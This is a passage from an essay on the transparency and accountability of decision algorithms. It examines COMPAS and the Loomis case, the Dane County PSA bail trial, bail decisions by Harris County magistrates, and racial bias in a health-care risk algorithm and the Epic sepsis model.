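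The ethicist Alex London replies that medicine has never insisted on knowing how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone could explain its effects, with good reason, because they had seen that it worked. Maya Krishnan, whom Stader criticised for looking only at results, argues that people usually want to understand how an algorithm works for the sake of something else, such as safety or fairness, which they can often test for directly.

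Testing a model is enough only if the tests resemble its future use. Suppose a table lowers a patient's predicted risk of dying if she is on oxygen, because past patients on oxygen got close attention from nurses. The table would do well in tests on those patients, so the tests would not reveal any danger. But a doctor who read the line about oxygen would see at once that the hospital must not use the table to decide who gets close attention, because it would take that attention away from patients on oxygen.

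This is a good reason to choose the readable model when the two perform about equally well, but not to give up a large improvement. If a points table detects 90 of every 100 cancers and a neural network detects 96 in a proper trial, with no more false alarms, a hospital that insists on the table should be able to explain what benefit justifies missing the other six.

### Whether to ask more of machines

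We accept a judge's written reasons for a sentence without expecting a description of the brain activity behind it, though the bystander experiment suggests that people can sincerely give the wrong reasons. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who call for algorithmic transparency often demand more of machines than of humans. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend this double standard in at least some situations.

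There are good arguments for holding programs to the higher standard. A faulty score harms defendants in every court that uses it, while a prejudiced judge harms only those in one courtroom. We can also guess much of what another person will pay attention to, but it is harder to guess what will affect a program. Delphi's answer about killing a tyrant changed when the word was written with a capital T, and no one would think of testing a judge for that. The higher standard is also easy to apply, since an auditor can run ten thousand test cases on a program overnight.

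If a hospital rejects a program because no one can explain its answers, the decision goes back to doctors, who can't fully explain theirs either and whose errors the hospital may never have counted. It is reasonable to demand more information about the program than about the doctors, but unreasonable to use that double standard to choose the doctors without looking at their record.

### Making goals and results public

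In this dispute, "transparency" usually means disclosing how an algorithm works internally. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, think the public mostly needs institutions to disclose something else instead: the algorithm's goal, how its makers made that goal measurable, and how well the algorithm achieves it, with the evidence. A hospital might say that it wants fewer patients to fall ill again after going home, that it measures this by readmissions within 30 days, and that its program misses a certain share of those readmissions. Members of the public could then object, without knowing anything about neural networks, that a patient who dies at home is never readmitted and so counts as a success.

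Loi and colleagues contrast this with a popular kind of explanation, which names a change that would have altered the outcome, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned £2,000 more". This can help the applicant next time, but it assumes that the bank should judge people by income. It also can't reveal unfairness that shows up only when somebody looks at many decisions together. If a lender uses postcodes in a way that shuts out one ethnic group, each rejected applicant may get a true explanation that never mentions ethnicity.

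Their proposal overlaps with what Stader wants makers to disclose, but it also includes the algorithm's performance. They go further than he does in arguing that if an algorithm pursues a justified goal to a justified degree and the institution uses it consistently, all the resulting decisions are justified, including those based on wrong predictions. This is plausible for a rule that sets the order of a waiting list. It is harder to accept when a rule sends home a patient with a bleeding ulcer. She might agree that the hospital chose its rule well and still think somebody should have listened when she said she felt faint.

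### What a patient is owed

The public may be satisfied with an algorithm's goals even if a particular patient has no reason to accept its advice. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to live to see her granddaughter born in six months. Her doctor would have chosen chemotherapy, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. The doctor can't explain the recommendation. He knows only that the algorithm maximises quality-adjusted life years, a measure that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year, and that on average it gets better results than doctors.

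Suppose that palliative care would give Alice three months at 80 percent of full quality, and chemotherapy seven months at 30 percent. Palliative care gives more quality-adjusted months, 2.4 against 2.1, so the algorithm is right by its own measure to recommend it, but Alice will miss the birth. The algorithm may instead have predicted that chemotherapy would not keep her alive for six months, or that it would cause more pain than she could bear. In either of those cases she might well accept the recommendation, so she needs to know the reason for it.

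Publishing all of an algorithm's weights might show a patient how much her age and blood count contributed to its answer, but it would not connect the answer to anything she cares about. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a medical decision should fit the patient's values and that she should be able to understand why it does, so good evidence that it fits is not enough. If a doctor who had known her for thirty years said "trust me" and chose correctly, he would still have taken the decision out of her hands.

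They propose a hypothetical system that sets out the values behind its advice, so that doctor and patient can discuss them. They think entering Alice's preferences into the program in advance would not be enough, because it is hard to plan for events like a grandchild's birth. A more modest remedy might help a lot. The program could report its forecasts separately, giving the chance of surviving six months and the likely pain under each treatment, and leave the doctor and Alice to weigh them.

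Patients may also accept anything that sounds like a reason. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which someone asked to go ahead of people at a photocopier to copy five pages. With no reason given, 60 percent agreed. Adding "because I'm in a rush" raised this to 94 percent, and "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, raised it to 93 percent. When the request was for 20 pages, the empty reason worked about as well as no reason. People may listen more carefully when more is at stake, but the experiment suggests that patients' agreement is not a reliable test of an explanation.

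### Where inspection fails

The county's audit depended entirely on access to the system, which owners can refuse. Without that access, algorithms lose most of their advantage over people in how fully they can be inspected. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that public agencies often buy their algorithms from private firms, which want to keep the details secret to protect their value. Outsiders can still compare scores with outcomes, as the news organisation ProPublica did with COMPAS. But they can't retrain the model or change one input to see its effect, so they are in roughly the same position as someone auditing the police from their paperwork.

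Companies that run web searches or online advertising take in so much data that they may not store what an auditor would need. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require them to keep these records, and note that after the 2008 financial crisis Congress made firms keep a record of every transaction in the $400 trillion swaps market. Without such rules, they warn, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than it is now.

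An audit also goes out of date. If the county retrains its program every month, the auditor's report describes a version that no longer exists, unless someone keeps a copy of each version and repeats the tests. But without updates, which some agencies can't afford, a program may keep making what Koepke and Robinson call "zombie predictions", which reflect conditions that have since changed. The program can even help change those conditions. Busuioc describes how a false prediction of high crime in one area brings more police there, who make more arrests, and those arrests become new data that seem to confirm the prediction.

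Nobody can read a very large network, but auditors can still test its behaviour, and Kleinberg and colleagues never relied on reading. However, auditors can't test every possible input. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but the sensible ones are still far too many to try.

Kleinberg and colleagues' argument fits a language model less well for another reason. They limit it to programs trained to predict a particular outcome, and the most useful question in their audit is whether that was the right outcome to choose. If an employer asks a general-purpose language model which applicants show "leadership", nobody has chosen a measurable outcome for the auditor to examine. Jung and colleagues warn that such systems might favour vague ideas of leadership or "fit" that put some groups at a disadvantage. An auditor can still vary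 the names on the applications and compare the results. She can also ask the model for its reasons, though the reasons it gives may not be the real ones.

Even a complete audit of a program covers only part of a decision a person makes with its help. A judge might follow high scores for southerners and ignore them for northerners, and a test of the program alone would not reveal this bias. To detect it, the court would need to record each time a judge departs from the score. Kleinberg and colleagues think this is feasible, and it would also make the judge easier to inspect.

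### From a finding to a remedy

Busuioc uses a three-part definition of accountability. People must provide information about what they did, explain and justify it when questioned, and face possible consequences. An audit supplies the information and may prompt an explanation, but it cannot impose consequences, so a county that receives a damning report can ignore it.

A weaker audit of human decisions can achieve more than a better one published in a journal years later if a court is willing to act on it. In *Floyd v. City of New York*, a federal court ruled that the police had made stops in a racially discriminatory way. The plaintiffs' evidence included a statistical analysis much like the one that Jung and colleagues criticise for understating the disparity.

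Once someone decides to act, an algorithm is usually easier to correct than people are. The county can change its target in an afternoon, and every later score will reflect the change. To correct the parole judges, someone would have to find out whether they were hungry, tired or bored, persuade each of them to behave differently, and check years later whether it had worked. Meier and colleagues suggest mandatory breaks, which might help, but nobody can test them on last year's cases first, as the county could with a new target.

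The county's auditor could try hers on last year's cases. She might report that the new target narrows the gap between north and south from ten points to four, but that a few more people who miss a hearing will go unflagged. The county would still have to decide whether the fairer treatment is worth the extra missed hearings.

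## Risk scores in court and the value choices inside them

American courts face the same kind of choice whenever they use a risk score, whether or not anyone notices. The four positions disagree about whether a score contains judgements that no calculation could have made, and whether inspecting the score reveals them.

Frost (2024), in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives a reason to think public decisions need such judgements. The article is about public administration, but much of it applies to courts. Officials often have to choose between people's rival interests without clear instructions from voters. Frost argues that they can best do this by debating with colleagues and using unwritten know-how, and that machine learning is poorly suited to both. On this view, the problem would remain even if the models were unbiased and easy to understand.

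### Two scores and how they reach a judge

The company Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. According to ProPublica, the scores come from 137 questions that either the defendant answers or staff fill in from criminal records. A three-bar chart shows the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Wisconsin, judges receive the chart attached to a report on the defendant's background, which the court orders before sentencing. Northpointe has said that the formula uses factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job, but it keeps the calculation secret.

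The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a risk-scoring tool for bail hearings. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, explain that it uses nine factors covering age and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates, and does not use race or gender. It gives one score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. The judge may follow, change or ignore the recommendation. Anyone can look up online how the PSA works.

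The second formula also accounts for the county's resources and how much misbehaviour it will tolerate (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). This keeps the forecast separate from the threshold, so a county can argue about one without changing the other. With COMPAS, a judge may take the word "high" for a finding, although somebody had to decide where "high" begins.

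COMPAS also takes gender into account in some way, while the PSA doesn't. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, which did not use Northpointe's separate test for women, 61 percent of the men with a high COMPAS score reoffended within two years, compared with 48 percent of the women. A score that treats men and women alike can therefore overstate women's risk, but one that corrects for this will rate a man as riskier than a woman with the same record. The data can't settle whether a court may hold men's higher reoffending rate against him.

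Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* that most risk assessment tools in American criminal justice are now transparent, including the PSA, and argue that courts should use only transparent ones. COMPAS, the tool that made the subject famous, is not transparent.

### ProPublica against Northpointe

In May 2016, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched these to criminal records by name and date of birth, which produced a wrong match in nearly 4 percent of a sample they checked. They counted a medium or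 high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are their results for the Black and white defendants whom they could follow for long enough:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
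| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |

The false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score, was 45 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The opposite mistake was more common with white defendants, as 48 percent of white reoffenders had a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black reoffenders.

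Northpointe rejected the analysis, arguing that a given score meant much the same for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's own figures largely support this: among those with a medium or high score, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder to ProPublica, also concluded that the reporters had used faulty statistics and had failed to show that COMPAS itself was racially biased.

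The reporters made one clear mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that their dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. This hardly affects the finding about false positive rates that Northpointe objected to, because those rates depend only on people who did not reoffend. The mistake made COMPAS look better than it was, because it inflated the share of people with medium or high scores who went on to reoffend. That share was 61 percent in ProPublica's data, but the correction would lower it to about 52 percent if the score's error rates stayed the same.

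### Two kinds of equality

Both sides had their percentages roughly right, but they wanted different kinds of equality. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score usually can't provide both.

Suppose 500 people in one group of 1,000 will reoffend, and 200 people in another group of 1,000 will. In both groups, the score flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

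In the first group, the score flags 300 people who will reoffend. They make up 60 percent of everyone it flags, so it must also flag 200 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, or 40 percent of them. In the second group, it flags 120 people who will reoffend and 80 of the 800 people who will not, or 10 percent of them. Someone who will not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

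The same thing happens with other numbers. Let p be the share of a group who reoffend, t the share of reoffenders whom the score catches, and f the false positive rate. The flagged reoffenders are then tp of the group and the other flagged people are f(1 − p). If v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, then v = tp / (tp + f(1 − p)), which rearranges to

f = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If a risk score flags the same share of reoffenders in two groups, and the same share of those it flags in each group reoffend, its false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders it flags) can be equal only if both groups reoffend at the same rate, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly or flags no reoffenders. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. With the first two measures equal, that difference alone would make the false positive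 rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mostly because the score also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

A county could equalise the false positive rates by using a higher threshold for the first group. Suppose the score then flags 50 of the 500 people who will not reoffend, but only 150 reoffenders instead of 300. The court would wrongly flag 150 fewer people who would not reoffend, but miss 150 more who would. Flagged people in the first group would now have a 75 percent chance of reoffending, compared with 60 percent in the second, so members of the second group could complain that the court was jailing them on weaker evidence.

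One way to choose a threshold by calculation is to weight each kind of mistake by the harm it does and minimise the total. This leads to a single threshold for everyone, whatever the effect on false positive rates. The method assumes that only the total harm matters, not which group bears it, and the two sides disagree about that assumption.

This is good evidence that calculations contain human judgements, as Stader argues, and that inspection can expose them. Any score a court uses will favour one kind of equality over another, even if nobody at the company or the court thought about it. ProPublica never saw the formula and needed only the scores and a record of what happened next, which is transparency of performance.

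Seeing the formula would not have removed the problem, because the same arithmetic applies to a points table printed on a card. Manchanda and colleagues suggest that the debate about COMPAS's fairness might never have happened if judges and lawyers had known that the score depended largely on age and criminal history, but that seems unlikely.

How much a false positive matters depends on what the flag is used to decide. A mistaken flag might waste a place on a drug treatment programme, or it might send someone to jail needlessly. Northpointe built COMPAS largely for decisions like treatment placement, and the unfairness became much more serious when courts began to use it in deciding whom to jail.

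### Arrests and crimes

All of these figures treat an arrest as a crime. ProPublica used new arrests because Northpointe's practitioner guide says the score predicts a new offence within two years, and the company's 2009 study had counted arrests that led to charges. The figures therefore miss reoffenders who are never caught and can wrongly include innocent people who are arrested.

Suppose 300 of every 1,000 people in each of two districts commit a crime, but the police arrest 200 of those 300 in one district and 100 in the other. A score that accurately predicts arrests will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, even though they behave no worse. An auditor checking the score against later arrests will find that it works equally well in both places. The worry is realistic, since Jung and colleagues found that New York police were more likely to frisk Black and Hispanic people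 than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon.

Anyone who reads Northpointe's guide can see which outcome the company chose and object to it, but the guide doesn't show how far arrests distort the score. To learn that, a researcher would need evidence about crime that doesn't come from the police, such as surveys that ask people which crimes they have committed or suffered.

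### The Loomis case

Prosecutors in Wisconsin said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. COMPAS, a risk assessment tool, rated him as high risk on all three of its risk scales. The report to the court included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor urged the judge to use them at sentencing. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

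Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not challenge a secret formula, though a psychologist assessing his risk could have told him little more about how they reached their judgement. The defence's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also objected to the use of gender, and the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it.

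The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Loomis's appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), in an opinion by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley. The court answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could at least check the inputs. His report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, including that the police had arrested him 12 times. The court also held that including gender made the score more accurate, which benefited defendants as well as the justice system.

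Checking the inputs is useful because a clerk may have typed 12 instead of 2. But a defendant might also want to argue that arrests that didn't lead to a conviction should count for little, or that the formula counts the same events twice. Loomis could not make these arguments because he didn't know how much weight the formula gave each input.

The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS but limited how they could use it. A score must not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It may help a judge assess whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, as long as it is not the deciding factor, and the judge must give other reasons that justify the sentence on their own. These limits are hard to apply because an offender who is judged unsafe to supervise in the community will usually go to prison, so a score that informs the first decision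 often influences the second.

The sentencing judge later said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. He may have been right, but he had cited the risk assessment among his reasons at sentencing. Nobody could check his claim by rerunning his decision without the score, the way an auditor could rerun a program.

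### What a warning can do

The court also required a written warning with every report that includes a COMPAS score. It must list the limits on using the score and five cautions: the formula is secret; the score identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals; some studies had raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk; no one had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population; and its makers had not developed it for sentencing.

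To use a risk score reflectively, a judge has to know how to act on doubts about it. A judge might read the caution about minorities and then see a score of 8 for a Black defendant. If arrests are a fair measure of crime, treating the 8 as a 7 would probably make the forecast worse, since Black defendants with medium or high scores reoffended at least as often as white ones. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behaviour, the 8 is too high, but the judge can't tell by how much. The caution doesn't help the judge decide which is the case.

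It is therefore not very surprising that the warnings had no significant effect in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment. Loomis's own report already contained a warning, and the prosecutor still asked the court to use the score in the way the warning ruled out. A more useful warning would include figures. For example, it might state that 55 of every 100 people in the state with this score were arrested within two years, and that 30 of every 100 people who were not arrested in that time had a score at least as high.

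In a separate opinion published with Bradley's, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance to the particular defendant. This would come closer to reflected use, because a judge would have to apply the information rather than just receive it. It would also give a higher court an explanation to review.

But judges can explain a tool only if they understand it. Abrahamson wrote that the Supreme Court had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The court had also refused, over her dissent, to let Northpointe submit a brief. She cited a 2014 study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) predicted arrests as well as COMPAS did. If that result holds generally, a formula simple enough to explain in a minute would have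 served the court as well as the secret one it struggled to understand.

### A trial in Dane County

The best evidence on how risk scores affect judges' decisions comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai and colleagues ran what they believe was the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival. For even-numbered cases, staff gave the judge a printout of the PSA's scores, its recommendation and the defendant's record, while for odd-numbered cases the judge decided without the printout. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the defendant's job, family and time in the area.

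The trial assigned cases from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019. The preliminary results cover 1,891 people from the first year, each followed for 12 months:

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 943 | 948 |
| Release on a signature | 705 | 705 |
| Cash bail | 238 | 243 |
| Missed a court date | 276 | 282 |
| New crime | 264 | 259 |
| New violent crime | 49 | 60 |

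The two columns are nearly identical, and Imai and colleagues conclude that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge or the defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the data to compare each decision with the PSA's recommendation, including in cases where the judge never saw it. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the printout and 76 percent with it. The printout made the judge a little more likely to require cash bail when the PSA recommended it and a little less likely when it didn't, and these changes cancelled out in the totals.

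Whether the changes were improvements is harder to establish, because of the selective-labels problem. Nobody knows how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved if the judge had released them on a signature. The random assignment offers a way round this. The judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then offends, or by requiring bail from someone who would have been harmless. Researchers can't count the second kind of mistake directly, but it equals the number of harmless people in the group minus the harmless people whom the judge released. Since chance divided the cases, both groups should contain about the same share of harmless people. That unknown share cancels when researchers compare the groups, leaving

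change in mistakes = change in (released and offended) − change in (released and harmless).

In the preliminary counts for new crimes, the first share was about 1 percentage point lower with the PSA and the second was slightly less than 1 point higher. This suggests that mistakes fell by under 2 points, which could easily be chance in samples of this size. The same calculation gives slightly more mistakes with the PSA for missed court dates and violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement on any outcome.

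They also estimated that the PSA, deciding alone, would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge about who would miss court or commit a violent crime, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have done neither. This seems to contradict Kleinberg and colleagues' bail simulation, in which an algorithm did much better than judges.

The main reason may be the threshold for recommending cash bail. In the cases that the judge decided without the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and the judge required it for 25 percent. If unnecessary bail is as bad as a new crime by someone released without it, cash bail is right only for defendants who are more likely than not to offend. Fewer than 6 percent of the defendants committed a new violent crime, so by that standard almost any recommendation of bail to prevent violence is a mistake. A county that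 thought a violent crime was twenty times as bad as unnecessary bail would use a threshold of about 5 percent, and might find the PSA's recommendations sensible. The Kleinberg simulation avoided this difficulty by keeping the number of people in jail the same. The Dane County result therefore counts against letting the PSA decide with its present settings, but it doesn't show that the judge was better at ranking defendants by risk.

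Because the PSA's rules are public, others can try to improve them. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses the trial's data to look for better scoring and recommendation rules that are just as transparent.

The trial also suggests that the PSA, which ignores gender, may have widened the gap between men and women in how often the judge required cash bail. Without the PSA, the judge required cash bail from 21 percent of women and 26 percent of men. With the PSA, the figures were 16 and 28 percent. Imai and colleagues describe the evidence as only suggestive, and the sample included just 400 women. If the effect is real, it came from how the judge responded to the score, so inspecting the formula could not have revealed it.

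### Judges who resemble formulas

Manchanda and colleagues asked whether judges already behave like algorithms. They studied 22,361 bail decisions made between 2020 and 2025 by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. These were the harder cases, because the county automatically releases most people accused of minor offences. The magistrates released 17.5 percent of the defendants without requiring any payment in advance.

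For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for small decision trees that reproduced the decisions in court records. They collected every tree that did about as well as the best one, then set aside the decisions that none of these trees got right, about 18 percent of the total. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree at most five questions deep could reproduce at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. The researchers conclude that judges generally behave algorithmically.

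That conclusion is too strong, because a formula will fit well once somebody has removed the cases it can't explain. With those cases included, the best tree for each magistrate was right between 61 and 99 percent of the time, so magistrates ranged from closely resembling a formula to hardly resembling one.

The researchers read 100 of the cases that were set aside and found mistakes on forms, records from other counties that were missing from the data, and facts that the magistrate had learned in the hearing. For example, a magistrate released one man accused of a family assault but not another facing the same charge, because the second man's violence was much worse. The paper treats all of these cases as noise, but someone who thinks a court should decide on the particular case would see weighing the severity of the violence as part of a magistrate's job.

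The same study contains some strong evidence for using formulas. When the researchers matched similar cases, magistrates agreed with their own decisions 76 percent of the time but with each other's only about 55 percent. Facts missing from the records may explain some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94 percent of cases, so the two evidently treat youth very differently.

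Both risk scores and judges make a value choice about how to treat a defendant's age. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a risk score. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, after allowing for their records. But a court may also think a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old, which is a reason for leniency. A county that adopts a score weighs age by the same rule for every defendant, and if the formula is public, people can argue about it. In Harris County, the treatment of age depended on which magistrate was sitting, and researchers had to analyse 22,000 cases to discover this.

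### What would settle the dispute

Which kind of equality a court should prefer and whether youth should count against a defendant are value choices that can't be settled by collecting more data. A county can either make these choices openly or leave them to whoever wrote the formula. But several of the other disagreements are about facts.

A larger trial could show whether informing judges about a risk score leads to reflected use of it. One group of judges would receive no score, a second the score alone, a third the score with Wisconsin's cautions, and a fourth the score with its local error rates and a request to explain in writing how it applied to the defendant. If the fourth group departed from the score more often than the other groups given a score when it was wrong, and no more often when it was right, the result would support Stader and Abrahamson's view. If all the groups made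 the same decisions, courts would have little reason to rely on disclosure to judges as a safeguard.

The Harris County cases that no formula could explain would make another good test. Researchers could compare defendants whom a magistrate released because of something said in the hearing with defendants with similar records whom other magistrates released routinely. Suppose that 30 percent of the routine group reoffended. If only 15 percent of the first group did, the magistrates were learning something in the hearing that was not in the records, and a formula would leave it out. If the figure was also 30 percent, the hearing had not helped predict who would reoffend, and the magistrates would need some other reason for treating those defendants differently.

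## Clinical decision support and what doctors do with its advice

A doctor can usually find out more about a patient than a magistrate learns about a defendant at a bail hearing. She can take a pulse, order a test, or come back in an hour to see whether the patient looks worse. She is therefore well placed to check a computer's warning, and she can normally dismiss it. The dispute in medicine is more about whether a doctor still judges the case for herself after seeing the advice, and whether an explanation helps her do so, than about who has the final say.

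Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, borrow a definition on which trusting an algorithm means relying on it while relaxing the checks on whatever makes it reliable. By this definition, a doctor trusts a score once she relies on it and stops asking whether it suits the patient. Relying on the score while still asking that question is close to what Stader calls reflected use.

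Hanhart and Zohar also argue that a system's regulatory approval, its published accuracy and a hospital's decision to buy it are good reasons to trust the people behind it, but that even together they don't justify relying on its output for an individual patient. That conclusion is too strong because, as Bradford Hill pointed out in reply to Allport, doctors have only other patients to learn from. If a score is right for 95 of every 100 similar patients, a doctor has some reason to rely on it. But she needs to know whether her patient resembles those hundred, and she can't learn that from the published figure.

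### From an insurance claim to a doctor's screen

Other people make many of the decisions behind advice before it reaches a doctor. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

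The health systems first decided to give the extra help to the patients with the greatest needs. They assumed that these patients would benefit most, but an extra appointment may do little for someone who is already gravely ill. The assumption let them ask who would need care instead of who would benefit, which is harder to answer.

The developers then chose a target variable, the total cost of a patient's care over the coming year. Costs are easy to find in insurance data, and sicker people's care usually costs more. As inputs, they used the previous year's insurance claims, which record age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but they left out race. The claims reflect earlier choices, since a patient had to decide to see a doctor and the doctor had to decide what to diagnose and order.

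Someone also set two risk thresholds in the health system that the researchers studied. The software automatically identifies patients for the programme if their risk is above the 97th percentile. For patients above the 55th percentile, it shows their primary care doctor information from their records and prompts the doctor to consider enrolling them. It sends no prompts about the other patients.

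The doctor decides last, after the software has selected which patients to show her. She may think hard about each of them and still never consider a sicker patient the software left out.

### Equal costs, unequal illness

The auditors could see the scores and what happened to the patients afterwards. They could also see the inputs and the target, which ProPublica could not when it studied COMPAS. Their sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They compared how many chronic illnesses Black and white patients with the same score had.

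Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate how this affected who got help, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those the software automatically identified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

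The software had predicted costs well. Among the riskiest 5 percent, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 in the following year and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate forecast of their costs underestimated how ill they were. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Black patients may have had more trouble getting to a clinic or arranging childcare. They may also have trusted doctors less, and doctors may have treated them differently.

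The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target. These are the results for the 3 percent of patients whom each model rated riskiest:

| Target variable | Share who are Black | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
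| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the algorithm predict illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked at highest risk. The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same risk scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers had the algorithm predict a combination of health and cost, that excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

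The researchers' work is a strong argument for auditing algorithms. They found a fault, traced it to one choice, and tested a remedy on old data.

Stader could also cite this case in support. An auditor who checked only how well the software predicted its target would have passed it, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. To find a fault, the researchers had to judge that the programme was meant to treat illness and that cost was a poor measure of illness. They had good reasons, since such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, but a manager who ran one purely to save money could have defended using cost as the target.

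However, disclosing that the target was cost would not have been enough. Someone also had to measure how far cost diverged from illness, and for which patients. Cost was the standard target across the industry, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it.

The doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. If the health system had drawn patients at random from each band of risk scores, keeping each band's enrolment rate the same, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted illness from each band, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters such as which practice a patient attended, so the doctors may not be entirely to blame. A doctor might notice that one patient is sicker than her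 score suggests, but would need thousands of patients to see the bias.

### An alarm that doesn't ring

A system can have a sensible target and still predict it badly. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suits automatic warnings because early treatment matters. Hanhart and Zohar cite an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used. The evaluation found that the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis.

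In the evaluation, the model also had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.63. This means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUROC of 1.

A hospital could catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but with a model this weak it would also get many more false alarms. Suppose that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow two bell curves of the same width that give an AUROC of 0.63. A threshold that catches 33 percent of the patients with sepsis will also flag about 18 percent of the others. To catch 80 percent, the hospital would have to flag about 65 percent of the others, and the nurses would soon start to ignore the alerts.

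Keeping a doctor in charge protects better against false alarms than against missed cases. She can go to the bedside after an alarm and decide that it is wrong, but she gets no alert about a patient the model has missed. If she has come to rely on the alarm, she may even take the absence of one as a sign that the patient is well.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

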